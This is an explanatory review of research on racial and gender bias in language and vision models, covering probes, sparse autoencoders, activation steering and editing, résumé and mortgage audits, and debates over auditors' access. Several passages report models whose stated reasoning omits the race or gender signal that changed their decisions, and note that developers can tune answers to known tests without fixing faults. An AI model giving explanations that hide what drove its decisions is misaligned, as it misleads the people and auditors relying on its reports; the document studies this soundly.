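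The predictions scored an average of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age and 0.66 for race, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores depended heavily on the organ. For race, the score was 0.79 in skin but only 0.53 in the pancreas.

When Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the network's average scores fell by just 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that it was not mainly recognising diseases that are more common in one group. Other explanations remain, such as pigment in the skin or differences in which patients doctors send for a biopsy. The researchers also point out that predicting race from an image shows where a diagnostic model could use race, and therefore where to check, but not that the model does use it.

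A probe that fails is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better classifier or more data might succeed.

### Looking for a representation of race

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, since networks spread one concept over many activations and use each activation for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any particular input. The features must contain enough information to rebuild the original activations:

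h ≈ Wz + b

Here z is the list of features, and each column of W is one feature's direction in the activations. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the text that activates it most.

A feature's public label can be misleading. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active in hospital notes about replacing heart valves.

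Researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for race in two of Google's Gemma 2 models as the models processed hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race. From about 16,000 features, the researchers picked the one that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. On its own, this feature scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was active on the words "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

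The feature's response to explicit racial terms suggests that it has something to do with race itself. But it also responds to mentions of cocaine, so it does not represent race alone. It may be closer to a record of what American text tends to mention alongside Black people.

Ahsan and Wallace then increased the feature's value while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays, and asked the models whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a similar feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. Race did not appear as a reason in any of the models' explanations.

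This shows that the models can act on an association between Black patients and violence, but not how often they do so with unaltered notes, because the researchers chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The researchers also prompted the models to state the patient's race before answering, so the models may have been responding partly to the race they had just written down.

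### Mortgage decisions that ignore the applicant's name

A model whose decisions look fair can also contain a racial signal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of short mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which was typically Black in one and typically White in the other. Google's 48-layer Gemma 3 12B had to answer A to approve the loan or B to deny it.

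The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points. The model gave different answers in only 22 pairs, approving the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. McNemar's statistic is (12 − 10)² / 22, or 0.18, far below the usual threshold of 3.84, so an auditor running an ordinary paired test would have found nothing wrong.

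Tripathy and Buckmann also recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model produces its answer. For every layer, they calculated a difference vector, which is the average difference between the two versions:

μ = (1/N) × Σ (h_B − h_W)

N is the number of pairs, and h_B and h_W are the activations for the Black name and the White name in a pair. For example, if a layer had only two activations, with values of (10, 4) and (9, 4) in the first pair and (8, 7) and (7, 5) in the second, the differences would be (1, 0) and (1, 2), and their average, the difference vector, would be (1, 1). Averaging over many pairs cancels out the effects of individual names and leaves the consistent difference between the two groups.

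The vector's length grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers describe this as the model amplifying the racial signal and then suppressing it. But the vector was only about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of its growth between those layers therefore seems to reflect an overall increase in the size of the activations.

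To find out whether the signal could affect decisions, they steered the model by adding the vector to its activations:

h′ = h + d × α × μ

The direction d is +1 to move an application towards the Black names and −1 to move it towards the White names. The strength α is a multiple of the average difference, and the tested values ranged from 5 to 40.

In a sample of 100 pairs, the model approved 32 of the applications with White names. Steering these 32 towards the Black names at layers 18 to 24, with a strength of 40, turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Steering at early or late layers had little effect. Steering rejected applications with Black names towards the White names produced few approvals.

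The researchers also took vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late layers still contain information relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it by that stage. However, the late vectors are longer, so adding one at a strength of 10 makes a larger change than adding the layer 24 vector at the same strength.

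A placebo test repeated the analysis with pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the original vector reflects a difference between the two groups of names, and not just the effect of changing any name. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the placebo vectors were apparently not lengthened to match the original and may have reversed fewer decisions partly because they were shorter.

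Two other models made equally fair decisions and also had difference vectors that grew through the layers, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best in later layers, and it worked best on applications with Black names, the opposite of Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result because steering at the sensitive layers made its output incoherent. An auditor who finds a racial signal in a model therefore can't assume that it puts a particular group at risk.

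Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to check four layers of Gemma 3 for features that differed between Black and White names after accounting for the financial details. None of the leading features had a recognisable connection to race. The researchers suggest that the model spreads the signal for race over many features, or that an autoencoder with 16,000 features is too small to isolate it.

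Ahsan and Wallace did find a race feature with autoencoders of similar size, perhaps because they used each feature's highest value anywhere in a note, whereas the mortgage study's other tests used only the end of the prompt. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual neurons that contribute to biased answers, which would also be difficult if the signal is spread across many neurons.

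Tripathy and Buckmann showed that changing a model's instructions or training it a little further could make the racial signal affect the model's decisions again.

### What forty times the normal difference shows

A vector 1% the size of the activations becomes about 40% of their size at a strength of 40. No applicant's name changes the activations that much in the same direction. The experiment shows that the decision changes when a researcher adds the vector, but it is poor evidence of how the model decides in ordinary use.

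The paired test is much better evidence of how a normal difference in activations affects decisions, because swapping one name for another changes the activations by exactly the normal amount. The swaps reversed 22 of 1,500 decisions, in nearly equal numbers in each direction. If the effect of steering is roughly proportional to its strength, a normal difference would push the decision only a fortieth as far as the strongest intervention, which would matter only to applicants very close to the approval threshold.

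The word "suppressed" also implies more than the experiment shows. Gemma 3 might have learned to use race in lending decisions and then learned during post-training to ignore it. Or it might never have used names to judge mortgage applications, in which case there was nothing to suppress. Comparing the model before and after post-training could have helped settle this, but the earlier version approved every application regardless of credit risk. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of post-training is unclear.

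They suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such vectors does not systematically change decisions. The test would need to limit the vectors' strength, because a strong enough vector will disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to race, as probably happened with Llama. It would also need to compare the results with those from vectors of the same length pointing in unrelated directions, to check that the effect is specific to the attribute.

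### Removing the signal instead of adding to it

Removing a signal is a better test of whether a model ordinarily uses it, because the researcher takes away only what the model has computed itself. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, using models that answer questions about images. They generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing people at work whose sex could not be seen, such as a florist facing away.

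When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned the person's sex. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four usually answered "male", even for jobs that women mostly do. They labeled hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

The researchers compared the activations for each part of the image with lists of words such as "mother" and "father" to measure what the activations contained. As a check, they trained a probe on images in which the person's sex was visible, and it was up to 97% accurate. On the ambiguous images, the results of the two methods correlated only moderately (0.52).

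On the word-based measure, the activations for florists and hairdressers leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean faded before the output. The activations for firefighters leaned male throughout. The models called the florists male at least 82% of the time, although an auditor who looked only at the middle layers would have expected them to answer female.

Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the measured female lean, so the measure partly detects a stereotype about colour.

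To remove the signal, Marin-Llobet and colleagues constructed a gender direction d of length 1, by subtracting the average for male words from the average for female words. They then subtracted the part of the activations that pointed along it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

They did this at one middle layer of Qwen2-VL 7B, for the activations that came from the image. The table shows how many of 20 images the model called female.

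| Occupation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 13 | 6 |
| Preschool teacher | 12 | 8 |
| Librarian | 10 | 8 |
| Pilot | 9 | 6 |
| Firefighter | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are too small to establish the effect for any one occupation, but they all fell or stayed at zero. In a separate test, the researchers added a female direction to the activations for three occupations that the model mostly called male. The share of female answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while a random vector of the same length changed it by a few percentage points. This control is stronger than the placebo in the mortgage study because it shows that the size of the added vector doesn't explain the effect.

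These results are evidence that the model's guesses depend on a gender signal in ordinary use. That dependence is appropriate here, because the model was asked about the person's sex. The experiment didn't test whether the signal also affects decisions that shouldn't depend on gender, such as whom to interview.

When Ahsan and Wallace switched off the race feature in the smaller Gemma model, the share of Black patients in the stories it generated about cocaine abuse fell from 88% to 46%, so the feature had been contributing to the stereotype even without steering. Removing the feature did not reliably reduce racial bias in more realistic clinical tasks, perhaps because race also affects those answers by other routes.

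An auditor could apply the same idea to the résumé screener, starting with pairs in which the version with a woman's name is rejected and the version with a man's name gets an interview. The auditor would replace the part of the woman's activations that lies along the sex direction with the corresponding part from the man's version, leaving the rest unchanged. If the rejection became an interview, the decision depended on the screener's representation of sex. If it didn't, the name may have affected the decision in some other way, or the auditor may have picked the wrong direction or layer.

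### Associations that direct questions miss

White-box access isn't always necessary to find an association that a model doesn't normally reveal. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test to find such associations from outputs alone. GPT-4 had seemed almost free of bias when asked directly. On an existing test of ambiguous questions about social groups, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there wasn't enough information.

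The researchers instead gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels next to each. The score is:

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it labelled eight pleasant words "white" and eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

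They also gave the models decisions to make. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a couple called Julia and Ben, then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for the wedding workshop. A one-point increase in the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a stereotyped decision. This link may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt and the decisions closely resembled the word lists. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time, which is how many employers would use a résumé screener.

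These models are now old, but *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent ones. It reports that safety training reduces bias on tasks that look like bias tests but leaves stereotyped associations in place on other tasks. On one question-answering task, where 0.5 is neutral and higher scores are more stereotyped, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16, so its answers went strongly against the stereotype. The test's format seems to have determined this result more than any underlying association did. Grok 4.1 averaged above 0.82 across all the tasks.

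Bai and colleagues also checked how closely the word scores match a model's internal associations. They had no access to GPT-4's internals, so they compared its scores with associations in two other OpenAI models that turn text into lists of numbers, and found a correlation of only 0.36 for individual prompts. In Llama 3 8B, an open model whose internals they could inspect, the two measures agreed when averaged over many prompts but not for individual ones. An association in the outputs is therefore not a reliable measurement of what a model represents. But finding one there weakens the argument that auditors need white-box access to detect such associations. Tripathy and Buckmann are right that one fair result doesn't rule out bias elsewhere, but an auditor can often address this by testing more kinds of question.

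### Whether encoding race is itself a bias

A language model that could not distinguish names associated with different groups would be worse at many legitimate tasks. For example, it could not help an employer check whether its shortlists favour White applicants. Bai and colleagues note that a model with no associations at all might be unable to recognise a stereotype. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should try to eliminate demographic representations.

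Some evidence suggests that failing to represent race can make bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Post-training reduced the share of answers that agreed with openly racist statements from about 50% to 8%. But when the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64% to 91%, compared with 50% for random choice. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the share was only 38.5%.

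Sun and colleagues suspected that the model treated "black" and "white" as colours in the matching task, so the safeguards it had learned for race did not apply. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race. The share of negative pairings fell from 97% to 71%. The model produces these replacement activations by itself, unlike those created by steering at many times the normal strength. Training the model to read the words as racial terms reduced the share further, to 42%.

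The study covers one ambiguity in one family of models, and people may disagree about whether linking the colour black with a revolver is racial bias. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that less information about race always means less bias. The model did better when it represented race explicitly, just as the college could correct for bias in teachers' letters only if it knew applicants' race.

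A demographic signal that never affects a model's own answers can still cause harm if another system uses the model's activations directly. Image search engines and some hiring tools compare items by the lists of numbers a model produces for them, so they bypass any safeguards in the model's written answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on their ambiguous pictures. For florists and preschool teachers, 70% to 80% of the most similar reference images showed women, although the models had mostly called the same florists male. The researchers consider the result preliminary because their reference images showed women mostly indoors and men mostly outdoors, so the system may have matched the pictures by setting.

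## Whether bias can be prevented without understanding the model's internal decisions

Developers want to stop a model from discriminating whether or not anyone can find race or sex in its activations. One view is that they can't do this reliably until they understand how the model reaches its decisions. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Tests show how a model treats the inputs that someone tried, and no others.
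2. The training data don't settle what the model learns.
3. The reasons a model gives can leave out what mattered.
4. So assurance about untried inputs requires knowledge of the model's internal process.
5. Researchers can get that knowledge.

### What tests, data and stated reasons leave open

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave unless the auditor makes some assumptions about it. Testing can reveal a discriminatory decision but can't prove there are none. A developer who knows what the tests contain can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

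The assumptions can be modest, though. Suppose an employer draws 3,000 real applications at random, swaps the names, and finds that no decision changes. It can then be 95% confident that swapping names would change fewer than one in 1,000 decisions in the same pool. If the pool holds 200,000 applications, up to 200 people could still be affected. Many employers would accept that risk, though some of the people affected would not. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* cites work by Chaudhary and colleagues that puts a similar limit on how often a language model gives biased responses to matched prompts. Such limits hold only while the applicants, the instruction and the model stay the same.

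The claim about training data is easier to accept. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues note in *Auditing AI* that one dataset can produce both discriminatory and fair hiring systems, depending on how developers use it. The student models that came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers are an extreme case. But this is a reason to examine the finished model instead of its data, which an auditor can do from outside.

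Much the same is true of stated reasons. Models do leave race and religion out of their explanations, as the search for unverbalized biases showed, but the researchers found those biases with paired tests, without examining the models' activations.

The argument therefore depends on inputs that differ in kind from the ones an auditor tried.

### Instructions that stopped working in realistic prompts

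*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that such inputs matter. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks tested this with 111 real IT résumés, changing the names to signal race and sex. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

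The instructions worked in bare prompts, where the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all conditions, the largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, and some individual instructions produced larger gaps.

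Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, so they deleted phrases such as "people from all backgrounds". The gaps stayed about the same size, and their cause remains unknown.

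Removing names didn't prevent the bias either. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college may also signal prestige or region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

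The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They also closely examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the demographic signal, and found no acknowledgment of that signal in its reasoning.

Other evidence on instructions is mixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that instructions reduced bias much more in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, so newer models may follow them better. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) found that telling three models to adopt various personas changed the tone of their writing but not the disparity between groups. This fits the idea that a prompt can change how a model writes without changing its underlying decisions much, although adopting a persona is different from being told to be fair.

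The résumé experiment shows that passing a simple test is poor evidence that a model will be unbiased on a realistic prompt. Ordinary paired tests exposed every one of these gaps once the prompts were realistic, so the experiment doesn't show that testing fails. An employer with one fixed prompt can test it, but testing is harder for an employer with 200 vacancies, each with its own description. Detecting a three-point gap took about 380 pairs in the earlier example, so checking every vacancy would take about 76,000.

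The models in the experiment are also from 2024 and 2025. In 2026, researchers found little or no name-based bias in five newer models, but they used short prompts, and the older models had also looked fair on short prompts.

### Editing race and gender in the activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models instead of instructing them. This required white-box access, so they used four open models and left out the commercial ones.

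They took their directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, in which only the person's race or gender varied. At each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each of two groups, such as people with typically White names and people with typically Black names. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each entry by how much that activation normally varies. Rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
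3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u).
4. Whenever the model processes a prompt, move its activations along u until they reach the midpoint: h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

The researchers did this for race and gender together, in every layer and at every word or part of a word.

Suppose a layer has two activations that vary equally, and the group averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 7.8 and 2.8 along this direction, and their midpoint is 5.3. An applicant with activations of (3, 4) lies at 4.8, so the edit moves her 0.5 along u to the midpoint, which changes her activations to (3.4, 4.3). The edit moves every other applicant to 5.3 as well, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish between them.

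Deleting the direction, as researchers did with gender in the image models, would have moved this applicant by 4.8 instead of 0.5. In early trials, this cruder method stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers.

With the edit, gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even in the prompts where the written instructions had failed. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although the researchers had derived the edit from scenarios that stated or signalled race in other ways. This is their best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

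The cost in general ability varied by model. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A loss of 3.7 points might deter an employer from using Gemma 3 12B. In prompts where the models were already fair, the edit changed their acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

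The result is impressive because directions found in one kind of text worked on another, but it has only been shown for the tested prompts. The edit equalises applicants along one direction per attribute, and a model could represent the same information in other directions. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. They also judged success by the gap in interview rates, which can be near zero even when changing an applicant's race or gender changes individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

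### Edits that generalised poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, short profiles of invented applicants for university places and jobs, in which only the name signalled race.

Instructions worked poorly here too. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in hiring more than doubled its bias. Telling it that leaving race out of the decision was "very important" made it reject every job applicant, so it treated applicants equally but its decisions were useless.

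To edit the models, Nguyen and Tan first searched for a race subspace, a set of directions in the models' activations that together represent race. They took a model's activations for two applicants and swapped the parts that lay in a candidate subspace. If the subspace represented race, the model's decision on one applicant should become what it would have been with the other's name. They trained the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. In Gemma, the best swaps used 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions and gave the expected decision about 85% of the time.

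They then replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races. To score bias, they took the standard deviation of the model's decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) on the same profile under Asian, Black, Latino and White names, averaged it over profiles and multiplied by 100. Gemma's original score of 13.54 for admissions means the name changed the outcome for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

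| Task for Gemma | Source of the subspace | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Same task | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | Same task | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Hiring | Admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | Admissions, plain text | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated | Admissions, race implied by name | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 |

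In the first row, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names before the edit. Afterward it accepted 57.5% and 62.75%, respectively, so some of the remaining bias favored applicants with Black names.

The race subspace found in admissions also worked in hiring, but not when the profile was reformatted as a bulleted list. There, the bias score fell only because the edited model rejected nearly everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the model's entire state at that layer worked about as well as averaging the race subspace, so the improvement can't be attributed to finding where the model represents race. In Llama, the edit reduced bias in admissions by 32% but failed in hiring.

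Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap in their results. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position in the prompt. By that position the model has nearly reached its answer, and a subspace trained to change answers may include much besides race. Deleting 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone, which suggests that deleting that many is risky whichever dimensions are chosen.

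Later studies found that editing a model's internals can leave much of its bias in place or make it worse. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) examined language models that recommend items such as books and films. Removing a gender direction cut the models' internal bias to between a third and an eighth of its former level, but bias in the recommendations increased. In one case the output bias score rose from 0.381 to 0.588, while a change to the prompt lowered it to 0.362. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering reduced six models' preference for standard English by only 7% to 21% on one measure. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen another, so a developer who edits race and gender should also test age and disability.

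None of these methods requires a full explanation of a decision. Karvonen and Marks located a direction and edited it, and the edit worked even though they didn't find out why a careers page made the models favour some candidates, or how the models weighed race against experience. The edit still had to be tested, and every figure for its success comes from comparing outputs.

This affects the argument's last two steps. Researchers can now get only partial knowledge of a model's internals, and they still have to test any changes they base on it. Casper and colleagues themselves describe thorough analysis of large networks as an unsolved problem. The mortgage study found that steering affected different models differently, so partial knowledge of one model may not help much with another.

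### Whether records and probing are enough

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that preventing bias doesn't require understanding a model's internal decisions. They think the risk comes from the choices people make about which outcome to predict, which inputs to use and what data to train on, and that an investigator can check those choices with the stored data and the ability to run the screening algorithm. They also warn that without rules requiring companies to keep these records, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

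The case for testing a model without looking inside it is strong for a narrow scoring model. A screener with 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive only 1,048,576 different applications, and an auditor could run every one of them. Because no input would be left untested, the auditor would not need to examine the model's internal decisions. Most scoring models have more varied inputs, but the auditor still knows what the columns are and can change them one by one.

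Kleinberg and colleagues limited their claims to decisions that people make many times, with a training program, screener and dataset that are all fixed and stored. They said that other kinds of algorithm would need separate analysis, such as those used in search engines and online advertising, which change too quickly for anyone to reconstruct them.

A language model used to screen résumés doesn't meet these conditions. The employer didn't choose a label for the model to predict. The developer has the training data, and a training run costs too much for an auditor to retrain the model on a different outcome and see how the gap changes. The auditor can't list the possible inputs because they are open-ended text. The employer can also rewrite the model's instruction the day after the audit.

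The part of their proposal that relies on probing holds up better than the part that relies on records. An employer can treat the model version, the instruction and the layout of the application as a single fixed screener, store all three, and retest the screener whenever one changes, so an investigator has something definite to examine. These tests won't show whether a gap came from the pre-training text or the raters, but an employer doesn't need to know that to stop using the screener.

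### The dispute over auditors' access

Two papers from 2024 seem, from their titles and summaries, to disagree about how much access to a system an auditor should have. Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend it as the minimum.

Cen and Alur's main reason is that only the trained model shows how the system will behave. Training data, training methods and network design are all compatible with many different models. Among the ways of examining the trained model, queries reveal the fewest trade secrets. They also allow a standard audit that works on any system and doesn't need redesigning when a developer changes the network. In the earlier *Auditing AI*, Cen and colleagues compare querying a model to crash-testing a car without inspecting each part, and think it is often "more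 than enough".

Cen and Alur accept that querying a model can't reveal what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not help a rejected applicant find out why they were rejected. Development records can expose a bad choice early. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread posts that made people angry. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the objective might have questioned it sooner.

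Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access so that they can search more thoroughly for failures. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which changes to an input would most alter the answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also perturb the activations directly, on the theory that a model that stays fair when perturbed will stay fair on many untested inputs. Or the auditor can train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed bias returns. An auditor can do all three without being able to explain any of the model's decisions, so the case for access is stronger than the case that preventing bias requires understanding those decisions.

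The two papers differ less than they appear to. Cen and Alur agree that some audits need more than queries, and Casper and colleagues don't claim that every audit needs full access. They differ mostly over the question the audit has to answer. New York's law requires selection rates, and Cen and Alur argue that an auditor who knows the relevant mix of applicants can estimate those with queries alone. If the question is whether any realistic prompt could make the model discriminate, the results from Meta's careers page suggest that a standard set of queries would miss too much.

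Cen and Alur also consider who has the burden of proof, which may matter more than the type of access the auditor has. If the auditor presumes that a screener is fair unless there is evidence of bias, the employer gains by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes bias, the employer has to show that any gap is small. Suppose the two decisions differ in 10% of pairs, favoring men and women equally often. The employer would need about 2,700 pairs to show with 95% confidence that the screener's preference for men is below 1 percentage point. With only 50 pairs, the employer would pass if the auditor presumed fairness and fail if the auditor presumed bias.

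For now, many auditors have no choice but to study AI systems from the outside. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that they typically work without the company's cooperation, and hopes that regulators will require companies to provide data. Companies have lobbied against such requirements. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, and call the claim unsubstantiated.

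### Prevention from outside the model

The simplest way to stop a word from affecting a decision is to remove it before the model reads the application. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this with asking a model to ignore the word. They adapted 65 scenarios, such as a loan application or a possible promotion, from an existing dataset and varied only the person's race and gender. They measured how much each answer differed from the one the model gave when the scenario mentioned neither.

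When GPT-4.1 knew a person's race and gender, its answers differed by 3.85 points on average from those it gave without that information, on a scale where each point multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. The average difference rose to 4.85 points when the researchers told it not to discriminate, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. The instructions narrowed some gaps between groups, but GPT-4.1 still favoured Black people.

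The researchers then let the model send a censored version of the scenario to a fresh copy of itself, which couldn't be influenced by the removed words. GPT-4.1 used this option in only about a quarter to a third of cases when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, and it sometimes left in "he" or "she". An employer could avoid both problems by having ordinary software censor every application first.

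Deleting names from résumés is a counterexample to the claim that assurance about untried inputs requires knowledge of the model's internals. Whatever goes on inside the model, a deleted name can't change its decision on any future résumé. But this assurance covers only what the software deletes. Other clues, such as a line about Morehouse College or a career break, would remain. An employer could delete colleges too, but would lose information it may have good reason to want. Such clues are the strongest case for editing the model's internals instead, since Karvonen and Marks reduced the effect of a clue without having to list it in advance.

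Developers can also prevent bias by choosing better labels, without understanding the model's internals. The maker of the health tool did this when it stopped using cost alone as the label. Editing the old model's activations would not have been a sensible substitute, because the model was doing what its builders had trained it to do.

Developers can also build fairness into the objective. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made answers better overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Its remedy uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. The researchers labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, training adds a penalty:

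penalty = ½(μ − μ′)²

Here μ is the average reward for the model's answers to one prompt, and μ′ is the average for the other. Because the reward model is biased, one version of the method swaps words such as "he" and "she" in one set of answers, then scores both sets under the same prompt. If, under the woman's prompt, the answers written for a woman average 6 and the swapped answers written for a man average 8, the penalty is 2. The method then makes the same comparison under the man's prompt.

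This training reduced the differences and preserved the quality of the answers, and the model still adapted when race or gender was relevant. The developer has to be able to train the model but doesn't need to know how it represents race. The method can correct only differences that affect the reward model's score. If a condescending answer gets the same score as a respectful one, the penalty will be zero. The paper and the study of résumés used different tests, so their results don't show whether training or editing works better.

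Adjusting thresholds requires even less knowledge. If a screener gives women lower scores, the employer can lower the cut-off for women until the selection rates match, without knowing why the scores differ. In the United States this is generally illegal in hiring, because Title VII has barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. The adjustment is also imprecise. If the screener penalises career breaks, a lower cut-off for women also helps women who never took one, but doesn't help men who did.

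Finally, an employer can monitor live decisions. Metaxa recalls a lawyer who was negotiating a settlement with a large social media company over filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The company had told him it couldn't reduce the bias or track improvement. Metaxa told him the filters could be improved and described the evaluations he should ask for.

Monitoring can catch problems that earlier tests could not have covered, such as those caused by a new model version or a new kind of applicant, but only after the screener has begun rejecting people. If a screener shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, and women make up 40% of applicants, the gap will typically become statistically significant after about 310 applications. By then, about 12 women will have missed an interview they would have got if women had been shortlisted at the same rate as men. If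 a job attracts only 50 applicants, monitoring may never detect the gap.

The employer also needs to know applicants' race and sex, which many applicants don't state. It can avoid needing this information by rerunning a random sample of each week's applications with the names or colleges changed. That would show within days whether a new careers page had altered the screener's decisions, and the employer could switch the screener off before finding out why.
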